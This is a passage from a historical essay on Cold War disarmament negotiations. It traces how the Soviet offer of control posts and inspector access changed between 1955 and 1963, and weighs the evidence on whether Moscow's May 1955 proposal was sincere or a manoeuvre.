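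So Deadlock seems to describe the Defense Department fairly, but it is doubtful that it describes the President. Evangelista's own point about coalitions fits this evidence better than a single label for the whole country. That summer, officials who would have refused any treaty and officials who would have signed a verifiable one could agree to reject the old plan without first settling their differences. McDonnell, whose study covers Open Skies but not the May proposal, finds that great powers are more likely to cooperate on nuclear weapons when neither side expects to gain on the other and when cheating is hard to conceal. The nuclear ban proposed in 1955 met neither condition.

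The reply is weaker as a defence of how Washington conducted the talks. Washington could have disclosed the flaw in its own plan while Moscow was still considering it. Instead, the council chose in February to go on supporting the plan, and Eisenhower first told the Soviet leaders of his doubts at Geneva, ten weeks after they had made their offer. The government could also have sought a smaller agreement that avoided the flaw. In January, Bowie had proposed trying out inspection on a halt to the production of nuclear fuel. Inspectors watching for new production would not have needed to know how many bombs already existed. Dulles was inclined to side with Loper, who wanted Moscow to settle other disputes first. Eisenhower put forward a similar idea in his letter of March 1956, but by then he had made it depend on aerial inspection.

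## How far did Moscow later withdraw the offer?

Less than four weeks after Eisenhower's letter of 1 March 1956, the Soviet Union offered inspectors more than it had in May 1955. It narrowed the offer over the following year, and after August 1957 it refused to take further part in the Subcommittee. Moscow kept proposing control posts until at least the end of 1958, though it changed their proposed locations, but it withdrew the access that inspectors would have had to bases, depots and arms factories.

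### The plan of 27 March 1956

Andrei Gromyko's new plan dealt mainly with conventional forces, which states would cut to the ceilings of May 1955. Clemens and Griffiths report that the plan repeated the offer of control posts and added that a special agreement would list the posts and also cover the signatories' bases abroad.

The bigger change was in what inspectors could enter. The May proposal had given them access to "objects of control" without defining the term. Gromyko's plan listed these as "military units, stores of military equipment and ammunition", all land, naval and air bases, and factories making conventional arms and ammunition. An inspector who heard of an undeclared depot could therefore have argued that the treaty already gave him the right to enter it. If the host government denied that the building was a depot, he would still have needed someone to settle the dispute.

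Moscow also dropped the limits it had placed on inspectors during the first stage. The control organ would be set up within two months of the treaty's entry into force, and a month before the first cuts. A month was a short time to count an army of several million, but inspectors could have begun to establish the figure that the Soviet delegate had refused to disclose a year earlier.

Clemens and Griffiths conclude that Moscow had apparently agreed to inspection of all conventional arms, including those it meant to keep. They add that most commentators of the period overlooked this.

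The plan could probably go further because it left out most of the nuclear problem. It did not ban nuclear production, so inspectors would have had no reason to enter nuclear plants, and the problem of detecting secret bomb manufacture, which Moscow had called impossible, did not arise. Western delegates protested the omission. Gromyko replied that tying conventional to nuclear disarmament had been a serious obstacle to agreement, and he reaffirmed the whole May package.

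The plan listed some partial measures that states could adopt on their own, such as an end to thermonuclear tests, but the control posts were not among them. In September Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower that ground inspection "has value only if it is carried out as an integral part" of arms reductions. NATO's *The Soviet Declaration on Disarmament of 17th November* (1956), a paper for the alliance's ambassadors, quotes the letter.

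### The declaration of 17 November 1956

While Soviet troops were in Hungary and British and French troops were in Egypt, Bulganin sent Western leaders a long declaration on disarmament. About two-thirds of it concerned Egypt and the Soviet Union's peaceful intentions. Bulganin argued that the Soviet army could already overrun western Europe without nuclear weapons but had not done so. The NATO paper judged the declaration essentially a propaganda manoeuvre to divert attention from Hungary.

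In the remaining third, Moscow went back to a complete nuclear ban and the destruction of all stocks within two years. It promised a control organ with "all rights and functions necessary" for supervision but no longer listed the open sites. NATO's analysis called this a standard formula that left the old questions unanswered, but acknowledged that the declaration was only a summary and that Moscow might produce a fuller control plan if talks resumed. Talks resumed four months later and Moscow produced no fuller plan, so the declaration's brevity doesn't explain the omission.

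Moscow kept the offer of control posts unchanged. N.Z. Press Association's *Russia Calls for New Arms Talks* reported that observers at airports, ports and railway stations would watch for a sudden attack.

Moscow became more open to aerial photography. It had previously put this off to the last stage of disarmament, and in July 1956 a Soviet deputy still said that it had nothing to do with disarmament. Now Moscow would consider flights over Europe within 800 kilometres on either side of the line between NATO and Warsaw Pact forces, if the states being overflown agreed.

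The zone was symmetrical on the map but covered unequal territory. According to NATO, it would have covered all of West Germany and the Low Countries, much of France and parts of eastern England. On the other side, it took in East Germany, most of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and only a small piece of the Soviet Union. The text left the northern and southern limits open, and its reference to the area where the two alliances' forces "are stationed" might have excluded Warsaw Pact countries that had no Soviet troops. Clemens and Griffiths add that the declaration did not specify at what stage the flights would start.

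### What remained on 30 April 1957

The Subcommittee met again in March 1957, and the Soviet delegation opened with a plan based on the November declaration. Clemens and Griffiths suspect that this was a bargaining position Moscow expected to abandon. After Easter the new Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, said that since the West was not ready for a comprehensive agreement, his government would settle for partial measures.

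His proposal of 30 April confined the posts to the western border regions of the Soviet Union, the eastern United States, and the other NATO and Warsaw Pact countries. It also delayed posts at airfields until a second stage, after the largest armies had come down to 1.5 million men and states had eliminated their nuclear weapons. The May 1955 proposal had put airfields among the first places observers would watch.

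The geographical limit weakened the posts' ability to warn of a land attack in Europe less than it might seem, because trains bound for Germany still had to pass through the border regions. The delay in placing posts at airfields was more serious, because the posts would have given no warning of bombers until the bombers no longer had nuclear weapons.

Moscow withdrew almost everything it had offered on access. The control organ would work within the framework of the UN Security Council, and its tasks would include examining information that governments sent. Clemens and Griffiths find no mention of objects of control, unimpeded access to them, or inspection adequate to confirm the first cuts, all of which Moscow had accepted in 1955 and 1956.

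This mattered for the 15 percent cut in conventional arms that Zorin was proposing at the same time. In *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee*, Stassen told Zorin that with only partial inspection nobody could know what 15 percent represented. If a government has 30,000 tanks but declares only 20,000, scrapping 3,000 would be 15 percent of the declared total but only 10 percent of the tanks it has.

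Stassen suggested that each side instead list the weapons it would give up and deliver them to depots under international supervision. Inspectors could check 3,000 listed tanks without knowing how many others existed. The United States was thus adapting its plan, at least for a first step, to what it called the Soviet reluctance to report all its arms. Further cuts would depend on wider inspection.

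Zorin's offer on aerial photography was larger than the November one. He proposed a second zone in addition to the European one, covering eastern Siberia, Kamchatka, Sakhalin, Alaska and the western United States. It included about 2.78 million square miles of Soviet territory and 2.73 million of American, according to *Russian Plan*, a report in the newspaper *Press* (1957).

Stassen calculated that the zone would open 32 percent of Soviet territory and 77 percent of American territory. The two areas were nearly equal, since the Soviet Union was more than twice the size of the United States. The American part included nuclear test sites, large air bases and a major atomic plant, while the Soviet part was relatively undeveloped. Stassen wanted the two sides to open similar areas and similar shares of their territory, which was possible only if an ally such as Canada opened some of its own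 territory to make up the difference. Soviet diplomats said informally that the boundaries were negotiable.

Stassen did not object to fixed posts, but he wanted them to have radar and to cover considerably more ground than the first inspection zones. The two governments' disagreement about the posts was now mostly over their location and equipment.

### The end of the Subcommittee

On 27 August 1957 Zorin read out a government statement in which he accused the Western powers of using the talks to hide their preparations for atomic war. The UN Disarmament Commission's *Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Fifty-First Meeting* (1957) shows that even in this speech he restated the April offer of posts at large ports, railway junctions and main roads.

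Zorin was much harsher about inspection by air. The Western governments had proposed flights over the whole of the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, or over a smaller Arctic zone. He said the first plan would collect targets for an attack and the second would photograph empty wastes. He argued that no peace-loving country could open all its territory to flights given the existing tension, but that the obstacles would disappear if states banned nuclear weapons, cut their forces substantially and gave up their foreign bases. Moscow had used much the same reasoning in May 1955 about letting inspectors into factories.

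The Western delegations formally submitted their package two days later. The session ended on 6 September, and the Soviet Union did not return to the Subcommittee. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the negotiations whom Clemens and Griffiths follow, gives several reasons for the break. The four Western delegations had to clear European questions with NATO, which slowed the talks. Stassen had lost standing in Washington. The Western package required Moscow to accept every measure before any of them, such as a test ban, could begin. The Soviet government may also have hoped to influence the coming West German election.

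### Posts without access, 1958 to 1963

At the Surprise Attack Conference in Geneva in late 1958, Moscow said for the first time how many control posts it wanted. It proposed 28 in Warsaw Pact territory and 54 in the territory of NATO and CENTO, a Western-backed alliance in the Middle East, with six each in the Soviet Union and the United States.

Moscow had by then extended the idea of fixed posts to nuclear testing. In June 1957 it proposed posts in the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and the Pacific to supervise a suspension of tests for two or three years. In August 1958 experts from East and West agreed on a worldwide network of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten on ships, which would detect explosions with instruments. In July 1960 Moscow even offered three visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors, when the West wanted twenty. Khrushchev returned to "2 to 3" in December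 1962, and Kennedy replied that he needed eight to ten. Moscow would thus accept foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, provided that a treaty strictly limited their number and purpose.

In September 1959 Khrushchev proposed to the UN General Assembly that states disband their armed forces within four years and keep only police. Inspectors' powers would match each measure as states carried it out, and inspectors would have free access to all objects of control only at the end, once the armies were gone. The May 1955 plan would have given resident inspectors access to listed sites in the second year, while armies still existed. Khrushchev also called the 1955 proposals "a sound basis for agreement". His endorsement kept the posts formally on offer, but it is poor evidence that Moscow still stood by the old terms on access.

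In September 1961 Zorin and the American negotiator John McCloy agreed that each stage of disarmament should begin only after the previous one had been verified, but Zorin refused to let inspectors verify the forces that states kept.

The Soviet draft treaty of 15 March 1962 took the same position. Each stage would begin only after the control organisation had confirmed that the previous one was complete, a condition Moscow had refused to concede in May 1955. But inspectors could not examine arms that were not yet due for elimination. They would gain the right to go anywhere at any time, and to photograph from the air, only after complete disarmament. When the United States suggested inspecting territory zone by zone, Moscow called it espionage.

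Moscow's position shifted slightly in 1963. In March the Soviet delegate said inspectors could visit the launch pads of the few missiles that Moscow was now willing to let the two superpowers keep during disarmament. In July Khrushchev again called for measures to prevent surprise attack, and his delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, explained in August that these measures would have to accompany some partial disarmament. The phrase "measures to prevent surprise attack" does not alone show that Moscow meant ground posts, although it had usually proposed them for that purpose since 1955.

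The table shows how the three parts of the offer changed. A dash means that Clemens and Griffiths do not mention the subject when they describe the proposal.

| Date | Control posts | Aerial photography | Access for inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May 1955 | Ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, from the first stage | None | Information and budget records at first; in the second stage, objects of control still to be specified |
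| 27 March 1956 | Posts to be listed in a special agreement, which also covers foreign bases | Only at some future time | Military units, depots, bases and conventional arms factories; control organ set up a month before the cuts |
| 17 November 1956 | Same kinds of place as in May 1955 | 800 km on each side of the line in Europe | "All rights and functions necessary", with no sites named |
| 30 April 1957 | Western Soviet border regions, eastern United States, other NATO and Warsaw Pact countries; airfields only in the second stage | Zone in Europe; eastern Siberia, Alaska and the western United States | Control organ examines information from governments; no right of access to sites |
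| November 1958 | 28 in Warsaw Pact territory, 54 in NATO and CENTO territory | The earlier zones, extended to Iran, Japan and Okinawa | Ground inspection in a Central European zone |
| September 1959 | May 1955 proposals still "a sound basis" | After complete disarmament | Powers match each measure; free access after complete disarmament |
| March 1962 | — | After complete disarmament | Only arms due for elimination; free access after complete disarmament |
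| March to August 1963 | Measures against surprise attack, with partial disarmament | — | Launch pads of the remaining missiles |

### Why did the offer shrink?

The evidence on Soviet motives is thin. In *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965) note that they could not interview the Soviet participants and had to rely on circumstantial evidence. They look for causes in military strategy, foreign relations, the economy and the state of the Soviet leadership, but decline to say how much each one mattered.

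Soviet missile progress probably does not explain the changes in Moscow's offer very well, although the dates suggest a link. On 26 August 1957, the day before Zorin's speech, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile. Observers at a railway junction could do little about such a weapon, but that would be a reason to withdraw the posts, and Moscow continued to offer them. Clemens and Griffiths note that Soviet strategists expected a nuclear attack to need a massive follow-up by conventional forces, so the posts may have looked more useful to Moscow than to Washington. Bechhoefer also doubts that the missile test caused the walkout, since Moscow negotiated seriously about a test ban and surprise attack the next year. Missiles might still have made Moscow more protective of its bases and factories, where inspectors could have learned how many missiles it really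 had. But that would not account very well for the change of November 1956, which came nine months before the test.

Domestic politics explains even less. Khrushchev defeated his main rivals in the leadership in June 1957, but Clemens and Griffiths see no perceptible effect on the talks. If those rivals had forced him to narrow the offer, he could have restored it after their defeat, yet his 1959 plan left full access until the end.

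The timing of the first retreat fits the crises in Hungary and Suez. If Moscow wanted to change the subject, it had good reason to issue a sweeping declaration and little reason to fill in the details of inspection. But the crises would not explain why those details were still missing the following spring, or why Moscow made its first concrete offer on aerial photography in November 1956. Moscow also kept the control posts in its proposal, although posts in Hungary would have let foreign observers report the arrival of Soviet troops.

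Soviet speakers blamed the West. In a July 1956 report to the U.S.S.R. Supreme Soviet, the deputy B. G. Gafurov complained that the Western powers had withdrawn their proposed force ceilings as soon as Moscow accepted them, and had rejected the control posts too. He was largely right about the ceilings. In March 1956 the West had proposed 2.5 million men for each of the largest armies, instead of the earlier 1 to 1.5 million. He was less fair about the posts, since Eisenhower had said he could accept them together with aerial inspection. Gafurov also reported that the Soviet Union was cutting its forces by 1.2 million men on its own, after a cut of 640,000 in 1955. Moscow could therefore save money on its army without admitting inspectors, which may have made a treaty less valuable to it.

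Moscow made its widest offer of access six months after the American reservation of September 1955, which is a problem for this account. Western silence evidently did not make Moscow retreat immediately, though a second disappointment might have affected it more than the first.

Moscow may instead have been returning to its usual rule, which Vyshinsky had defended in 1954, that inspectors should have only the powers needed for the disarmament then under way. Under that rule, the small measures of April 1957 required little inspection, and the plans of 1959 and 1962 would open a country fully only once it had disarmed. The exception was March 1956, when Moscow offered access to all conventional arms while leaving nuclear plants out of the treaty. After it restored the nuclear ban to its proposals in November, access on the same scale would have meant opening those plants as well. But this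 doesn't explain why Moscow still omitted the list of conventional sites in April 1957, when its proposal again did not cover nuclear production.

The Western governments had about eight months to explore the exception. In the spring session of 1956 they pressed for Open Skies and for plans that included nuclear weapons. Washington was still reviewing its policy then and finished in mid-November, at about the time Bulganin sent the declaration that omitted the list of sites.

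## Was the offer sincere or a manoeuvre?

Western leaders were arguing about Soviet sincerity in May 1955. President Eisenhower said that the purpose of a summit was to discover whether the other side was "sincerely hoping to relieve tensions", according to The New Republic's *When the Big Four Meet* (1955). The magazine wrote that some of his critics thought it absurd to believe the Soviet rulers could be sincere about anything except their war on the non-communist world. Anyone who believed this could learn little from a Soviet offer, since they would see a generous one as just a more skilful trick.

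Calling the offer "sincere" could mean that Moscow wanted calmer relations with the West, an agreement on some weapons, or the whole two-stage treaty. It could easily have wanted calmer relations without wanting the treaty. Bloomfield and colleagues call a government sincere if it seriously intends to negotiate on a measure, even if it keeps its international ambitions. By that standard, they conclude provisionally that the new Soviet leaders probably wished to "do something" about arms to a degree that they had not before. They also allow that the leaders may never have intended to carry out any of it, and write that "we shall never know for sure".

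### The calendar of May 1955

The proposal was one of many Soviet moves that month, some conciliatory and some threatening. Most of the military items in the table come from the account by Bloomfield and colleagues.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Days before 1 May | Eight M-4 heavy bombers fly over Moscow in a parade rehearsal, and ten the next day |
| 8 May | Defence Ministry officials write in the Soviet press that the country can strike before an aggressor does |
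| 9 May | West Germany joins NATO |
| 10 May | The United States, Britain and France invite Moscow to a summit; the Soviet delegation in London submits its disarmament plan |
| 11 May | Premier Bulganin defends the plan at the Warsaw conference |
| 13 May | The US Defense Department says the new aircraft have changed its estimate of Soviet bomber production |
| 14 May | The Soviet Union and its allies sign the Warsaw Pact |
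| 15 May | The four occupying powers and Austria sign the treaty restoring Austrian independence |
| 18 May | The Western majority adjourns the disarmament talks |
| Late May | Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, travels to Belgrade to make peace with Yugoslavia |

West Germany joined NATO on 9 May 1955, and Moscow submitted its plan the next day. People who see the plan as a manoeuvre point to this timing, but the plan came too late to be an attempt to keep West Germany out. Soviet newspapers and radio had campaigned hard against the agreements that admitted the country, and Clemens and Griffiths find that this campaign seemed to fade once Western parliaments had ratified them.

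A wish to limit the new West German army does not explain the plan well either, since Moscow did not ask for a low ceiling on smaller countries' forces until July.

The summit invitation is no easier to interpret. Clemens and Griffiths suggest that Moscow may have meant the plan to prepare the atmosphere for a meeting of leaders. Moscow can hardly have drafted a three-part document on the day the invitation arrived, but it could see a summit coming. The notes in *Crisis prevention and the Austrian State Treaty* (1987) cite an article called "Toward a Big Four Talk", which *The Nation* had already published on 7 May.

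The plan also had an obvious cause in the disarmament talks. Britain and France made their compromise offer on the nuclear ban on 19 April, and three weeks later Moscow accepted its timing for the ban. The Soviet position may have been changing even before the summit invitation. In April the World Peace Council, an international organisation aligned with Moscow, unexpectedly postponed its next assembly, apparently to take account of the new Soviet line. The date of the proposal therefore fits a reply to a Western offer as well as it fits a stunt before a summit.

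### The case for a serious opening

Several Soviet concessions were precise enough to go straight into a treaty. A government that wanted only public approval would have had little reason to commit itself to figures, since a general call for peace is easier to make and binds it to nothing. Once Moscow had accepted a ceiling of 1.5 million men, it could not ask for a larger army than the American one without visibly retreating, and two years later the State Department was still holding it to equal forces.

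The admission about secret bombs is stronger evidence. In January 1955 the World Peace Council, which had long demanded an outright ban on nuclear weapons, began collecting signatures for its Vienna Appeal against preparations for nuclear war. Four months later Moscow announced that states could evade any control and make such weapons in secret. Clemens and Griffiths call this "entirely counterproductive" for the campaign, because it gave every sceptic a reason to refuse to sign. The admission also gave Moscow an argument against thorough inspection, but a government concerned only with public opinion would have left it out.

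The Soviet delegation also objected when the West moved to adjourn the talks on 18 May. If the talks had continued, Western delegates could have asked how many control posts Moscow had in mind and what inspectors would be allowed to enter, so an insincere delegation should have welcomed the adjournment. But the four Western governments outnumbered the Soviet Union and were certain to win, so it risked little by objecting. If a serious government would object eight times in ten and a manoeuvring one six times in ten, someone who began with even odds should raise the chance that the offer was serious to 57 percent (0.8 divided by 1.4). These figures are only illustrative, but they show how the objection can favour sincerity and still be weak evidence of it.

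Evangelista sees Washington as the obstacle to a treaty. His evidence about American motives is good, but it cannot show what Moscow would have done if Washington had accepted the proposal. Both governments may have been making offers they did not expect to carry out.

### What the Austrian treaty cost

One way to judge a government's sincerity is to ask what it gave up. Bowen's dissertation on how policymakers judge an adversary's reassurances describes the theory of costly signals, which holds that a state can make a promise believable by making a sacrifice that only a sincere state would make. Any state can talk about peace, so withdrawing an army is stronger evidence of sincerity.

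Moscow withdrew its army from Austria, which it had helped to occupy for ten years, and was preparing to leave its bases at Porkkala in Finland and Port Arthur in China. Western governments had been asking for deeds, and Bulganin cited the Austrian treaty, Porkkala and the cuts in the Soviet army as examples in a letter to Eisenhower in February 1956.

Western officials disagreed about how much Moscow had given up. The chairman of NATO's council told ministers before the summit that Moscow had made no substantial sacrifice and had gained "a new neutral zone in the centre of Europe", according to NATO's summary record. He feared that other countries would find neutrality attractive. The journalist Alexander Kendrick shared this suspicion and titled an article in *The New Republic* "Fishing for Germany with Austrian Bait".

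The withdrawals disprove the extreme view that Moscow would not carry out any agreement that required it to give up territory or military positions. They are much weaker evidence that it would have accepted control posts, because a government willing to bring its soldiers home, as the Austrian treaty required, might still find it intolerable to let foreigners in to staff the posts. The withdrawals also made it easier for Moscow to demand that every country close its foreign bases. By 1955 it claimed to have none left, although it kept large forces in eastern Europe.

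### The propaganda that Moscow did not make

In September the United States placed a reservation on the positions that Moscow had accepted in May. Soviet propagandists could have told the world that the Americans had abandoned their own plan, but according to Clemens and Griffiths, they hardly used the opportunity. The journal of the Cominform, the Moscow-led organisation of European communist parties, barely mentioned the reservation, and only on 25 November and 30 December. *International Affairs*, a Soviet journal that appeared in many languages, did not emphasise it either. Even the original offer received surprisingly little publicity. A Soviet magazine reported that many speakers at the World Peace Council's assembly in Helsinki in June regretted how little the West knew about it.

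An article from the Soviet magazine *News* shows the tone of that autumn. The *Pacific Tribune*, a Canadian communist newspaper, reprinted it on 23 September as *The Geneva problems* (1955). The writer found merit in Edgar Faure's idea of cutting military budgets and called the inspection proposals of Eisenhower and Anthony Eden interesting. He wrote that nothing stood in the way of agreement on the size of armies, because Moscow had accepted the Western figures. He did not mention the reservation, which Harold Stassen announced on 6 September, and may not have known about it. The only clue to when he wrote is his remark that the Subcommittee was meeting in New York, where its session had begun on 29 August.

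Soviet diplomats were less restrained and sharply criticised the American retreat in the Subcommittee and at the foreign ministers' meeting. In February 1956 Khrushchev told the Twentieth Party Congress that the West had gone back on its word. For several months, then, Moscow chose to complain to the governments concerned without complaining loudly to their voters.

Clemens and Griffiths suggest that Moscow did not want to alienate the Western moderates it hoped to win over. The timing supports this. The Cominform journal first mentioned the reservation nine days after the foreign ministers' meeting ended in failure, when there was less goodwill left to protect.

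Moscow mostly kept quiet when the West exposed itself, which counts heavily against the idea that it made the offer for that purpose. But its silence does not show that it wanted the treaty. Moscow would have kept quiet to keep the talks alive whether it hoped to sign a treaty or only wanted a calmer atmosphere.

### The cuts in the Soviet army

Khrushchev cut the Soviet army while the disarmament talks were making no progress. Bloomfield and colleagues put the reductions of 1955 and 1956 at more than 2 million men. The History Channel's *This Day In History* puts the total since 1955 at nearly 2 million, even including the further 300,000 that Moscow announced in January 1958. Foreign governments had no inspectors to establish the true figure, so the cuts reassured them less than a supervised reduction would have.

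Moscow's acceptance of force ceilings is more believable because it was already cutting its forces. But the cuts are poor evidence that it wanted a treaty, since it could discharge soldiers without signing one or admitting inspectors.

The Soviet Union also had its own reasons for wanting a smaller army. The low birth rate of the war years was about to produce a shortage of workers, and discharged soldiers could fill the gap. Moscow could also spend the money it saved on missiles, though Bloomfield and colleagues do not think military spending was an urgent burden in 1955, when Soviet industry was growing unusually fast.

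Khrushchev later explained the policy to his colleagues in a secret memorandum, *Khrushchev to the CPSU CC Presidium about a Further Reduction* (Khrushchev, 1959). Writing on 8 December 1959 to the Presidium, the party's highest body, he proposed that the Soviet Union discharge another 1 to 1.5 million men even if no other country followed. Nuclear weapons and missiles now defended the country, he argued, so a huge army was a waste. He expected the cut to help the economy, raise Soviet prestige and weaken the supporters of militarism abroad. He also asked why the Soviet Union kept such an enormous army if it had no plan to attack anyone. *Why Keep Such an Army?* (Evangelista, 1997), a study of Khrushchev's troop reductions, takes its title from that question.

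Khrushchev was not addressing foreigners in this document, so the reasons he gives are more credible than those in a speech. He described Soviet proposals and troop cuts as ways of putting pressure on the capitalist countries, which fits the view that the offer was a manoeuvre. But he also thought the cuts were good policy in themselves and was prepared to make them alone.

Khrushchev's memorandum of December 1959 does not establish what he thought in May 1955. By the time of the memorandum, the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile and launched satellites, and he may have been more willing to cut troops because he could rely on missiles. In 1955 the main Soviet long-range bomber was still the Tu-4, a copy of an American propeller aircraft from the Second World War. A historian needs the Presidium's discussions from that spring and the instructions to the delegation in London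 to learn what the leaders expected when they made the offer. Khrushchev's recollections are also useful, but he dictated them after he had lost power, when he knew how the talks had turned out.

### The case for a manoeuvre

Those who distrusted the offer focused on what Moscow could gain without a treaty. At the NATO meeting before the summit, John Foster Dulles said it was impossible to know whether the new Soviet attitude was permanent or only a respite in which Moscow would overcome its internal difficulties before becoming more aggressive. The council's chairman went further and described "a coherent and deeply studied policy" of dealing with each question separately and "sowing disunity among the West". By the end of the year, British diplomats had concluded that the Kremlin had changed its methods but not its aims.

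Soviet statements from the period give this suspicion some support. The Soviet press divided American leaders into "madmen", such as Dulles and Vice President Nixon, and more "sober" figures, such as the Democratic politician Adlai Stevenson. Bulganin said publicly that Moscow would support those in the West who wanted to ease tension. Bloomfield and colleagues infer that Moscow hoped to weaken the case for a hard policy, loosen NATO, make American bases less welcome and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. It could pursue all these aims "by political action short of agreements".

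Kolkowicz (1964) points out in *The Role of Disarmament in Soviet Policy* that the Soviet government had already proposed general disarmament in 1922, at its first international conference, in Genoa. Lenin's instructions to the delegation explained how to separate moderate opponents from the rest, and Clemens and Griffiths find that these instructions closely match Soviet policy in 1955.

On this view, the control posts were a clever choice because they let Moscow say it had accepted foreign observers on its soil. The access that inspectors would need to check the cuts still depended on a list that nobody had written. Moscow would gain a reputation for openness and give away little if the West accepted the posts, and the West would look impossible to satisfy if it asked for more. The posts might also cause trouble inside NATO, because they would appeal to Washington for military reasons,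 while West Germany would see them as a step towards making the division of Europe permanent.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, as Bloomfield and colleagues note, control posts had little mass appeal. If Moscow proposed them only to attract support, it was aiming at officials and generals, who were also the people most likely to notice what the offer left out. Second, the refusal of wider access is weak evidence of motive, because a government that planned to cheat would want to keep inspectors out of its factories, and so would an honest one that feared they would pick out targets for American bombers.

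The one-sided terms are better evidence of a manoeuvre. Moscow must have known that the United States would not close all its foreign bases in two years, and a government that hoped for a quick signature would not have asked for it. But negotiators often open with demands that they mean to drop, and Bulganin dropped both this demand and the two-year timetable in July, before any Western government had answered the plan. If he had been hoping for a refusal, he would have had no reason to remove the terms that guaranteed one. The new limit on smaller armies, however, suggests a manoeuvre, since it was certain to offend West Germany and its allies.

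Kolkowicz also quotes Khrushchev as saying in 1955 that if the Soviet Union disarmed, "We would certainly be torn to pieces." Khrushchev was probably thinking of one-sided disarmament, which Moscow had never offered, because he had just complained of people who watched the Soviet Union greedily and wondered how to disarm it. The remark therefore does not necessarily contradict a plan to destroy every nuclear weapon by the end of 1957.

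The Soviet missile programme does not prove bad faith either. Employment in Soviet research institutions rose by 23 percent between July 1955 and December 1956, which Bloomfield and colleagues take as a sign of a crash effort on missiles. But the United States signed a development contract for its own intercontinental missile, the Atlas, in January 1955 and gave it priority in September. Each government was preparing in case the talks failed, and would have done so whether or not it wanted them to succeed.

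### Did Khrushchev and Molotov agree?

Several men were competing to lead the Soviet Union in the spring of 1955, although the discussion so far has treated "Moscow" as a single decision-maker. Joseph Stalin had died in March 1953. Georgy Malenkov, who succeeded him as premier, lost the post in February 1955 after Khrushchev and his allies accused him of neglecting defence. Khrushchev then turned on Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister and one of Stalin's closest associates.

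Bloomfield and colleagues link this struggle to changes in the Soviet position on disarmament. In September 1954, when Malenkov and Khrushchev seemed to be working together against Molotov, Moscow agreed to negotiate on the Anglo-French plan. In February 1955, when Khrushchev needed Molotov's help to remove Malenkov, Moscow went back to demanding the immediate destruction of nuclear stocks. In March, as Khrushchev began his attack on Molotov, it became conciliatory again. On 9 March the Soviet press printed criticism of Molotov by Tito, the Yugoslav leader, and two days later Andrei Gromyko returned to the Anglo-French plan.

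Khrushchev may have used concessions abroad to weaken Molotov at home. Each one forced the Presidium to debate and vote, and left Molotov more isolated. By late April the Presidium had apparently decided to examine Molotov's conduct at a meeting of the party's Central Committee in July. If this is right, Khrushchev could use the May proposal to defeat Molotov whether or not the West accepted it.

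The theory would explain the sudden reversals of that winter, which otherwise look like confusion. There was some confusion too, since *Pravda* and *Izvestia* were still defending the old uncompromising proposal on 16 and 20 March, after Gromyko had moved on from it in London. But part of the argument is circular, because Bloomfield and colleagues count the softer position of March as one sign that Khrushchev was winning, and then use his success to explain the softening. Their other signs concern Yugoslavia, Austria and the promotion of eleven senior officers. They say only that Molotov's opponents were "possibly" behind the disarmament move of September 1954, and they cite no quarrel over the plan of May 1955.

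More recent work on Molotov makes the theory less certain. Roberts, in *Molotov*, argues that Molotov did not simply carry on Stalin's foreign policy. In his account, Molotov never welcomed the Cold War, and after Stalin's death he worked tirelessly for a collective security system covering all of Europe because he feared Germany and hated NATO. With those aims, Molotov had good reasons to support the May proposal, whose political declaration called for foreign troops to leave Germany. He and Khrushchev could have fought bitterly over Yugoslavia and over power while agreeing about disarmament.

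Molotov's later conduct does not show whether the offer was sincere. He may have believed in the concession on aerial photography that he made to the Western foreign ministers in November 1955, or he may have made it on instructions, since he had by then lost the argument in the Central Committee. If he did oppose the May plan, the whole leadership had not agreed on it as a deception, although Khrushchev could still have meant it as one.

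### Gains from acceptance and from refusal

The Soviet leaders may have wanted both a treaty and an advantage. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that some of them may have persuaded the rest that "nothing would be lost and much gained" if the West accepted. They describe Khrushchev's policies in general as ventures in which "all the bets were hedged".

If the West had accepted the force ceilings, the United States would probably have had to shut many of its foreign bases for lack of troops. The Soviet Union would have lost more soldiers, but it could have kept them in reserve training, and it was closer to the places where a war might begin. The nuclear ban would have removed weapons in which the Soviet Union was still behind. If the West refused, Moscow could present itself as the reasonable side and encourage Western critics of the arms race. The West neither accepted nor refused, and Moscow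 reduced its army on its own terms.

The view that Soviet leaders expected to gain from any reply explains why they put generous terms next to impossible ones, and why Moscow was calm when no answer came. Its weakness is that any reply, and any Soviet reaction, would be consistent with it. It can be tested only if we add a claim about which outcome the leaders preferred or thought likely.

The evidence about what Soviet leaders expected is fairly good. Bloomfield and colleagues believe that Moscow put its position forward "without great expectations for agreement", and the bomber flights of that spring support this view. The Soviet Union had very few of its new heavy bombers. It apparently flew every available one before the summit, including at an air show on 3 July, and many Western observers came to believe that the United States was losing its lead. The deception worked only if nobody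 could count the aircraft on the ground. If Soviet leaders had expected foreign observers at their airfields in 1956, they would have known that it might soon be exposed.

Soviet leaders might still have thought a few months of deception worthwhile, particularly if they wanted to look strong while they bargained. The flights suggest that Moscow did not expect an early agreement, but they do not show that it would have rejected one. Bulganin's changes in July suggest that it wanted the bargaining to continue. A government can reasonably want an agreement it thinks unlikely, and this seems to best describe the Soviet attitude to the force ceilings. It fits the nuclear ban less well, since Moscow itself had said that nobody could enforce one.

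### Would Moscow have opened the posts?

Moscow had more reason to set up the control posts than to carry out any other part of the plan. Observers at American bomber bases around the Soviet Union might have given it some warning of an attack, at least until the bases closed. In later years, observers in West Germany could have watched a new German army. Since many Soviet strategists still expected a nuclear attack to involve large conventional forces, Bloomfield and colleagues see no reason to doubt the offer merely because the posts could not monitor missiles.

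They add that Moscow did not need observers to learn of a Western mobilisation, because newspapers would have reported it. Much of the value of the posts therefore lay in reassuring Western governments about the Soviet army. That makes it more likely that Moscow would have opened them, since the posts could not reassure anyone unless observers were able to see something. But the habit of secrecy would have made Soviet officials reluctant to let observers look closely.

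The offer's sincerity is most doubtful for airfields. An observer at a heavy bomber base could have reported how few M-4s there were, and in 1957 Moscow proposed to delay the airfield posts until after nuclear disarmament. Moscow had less to hide at ports and railway junctions, where observers would have seen an army that the West already believed to be enormous.

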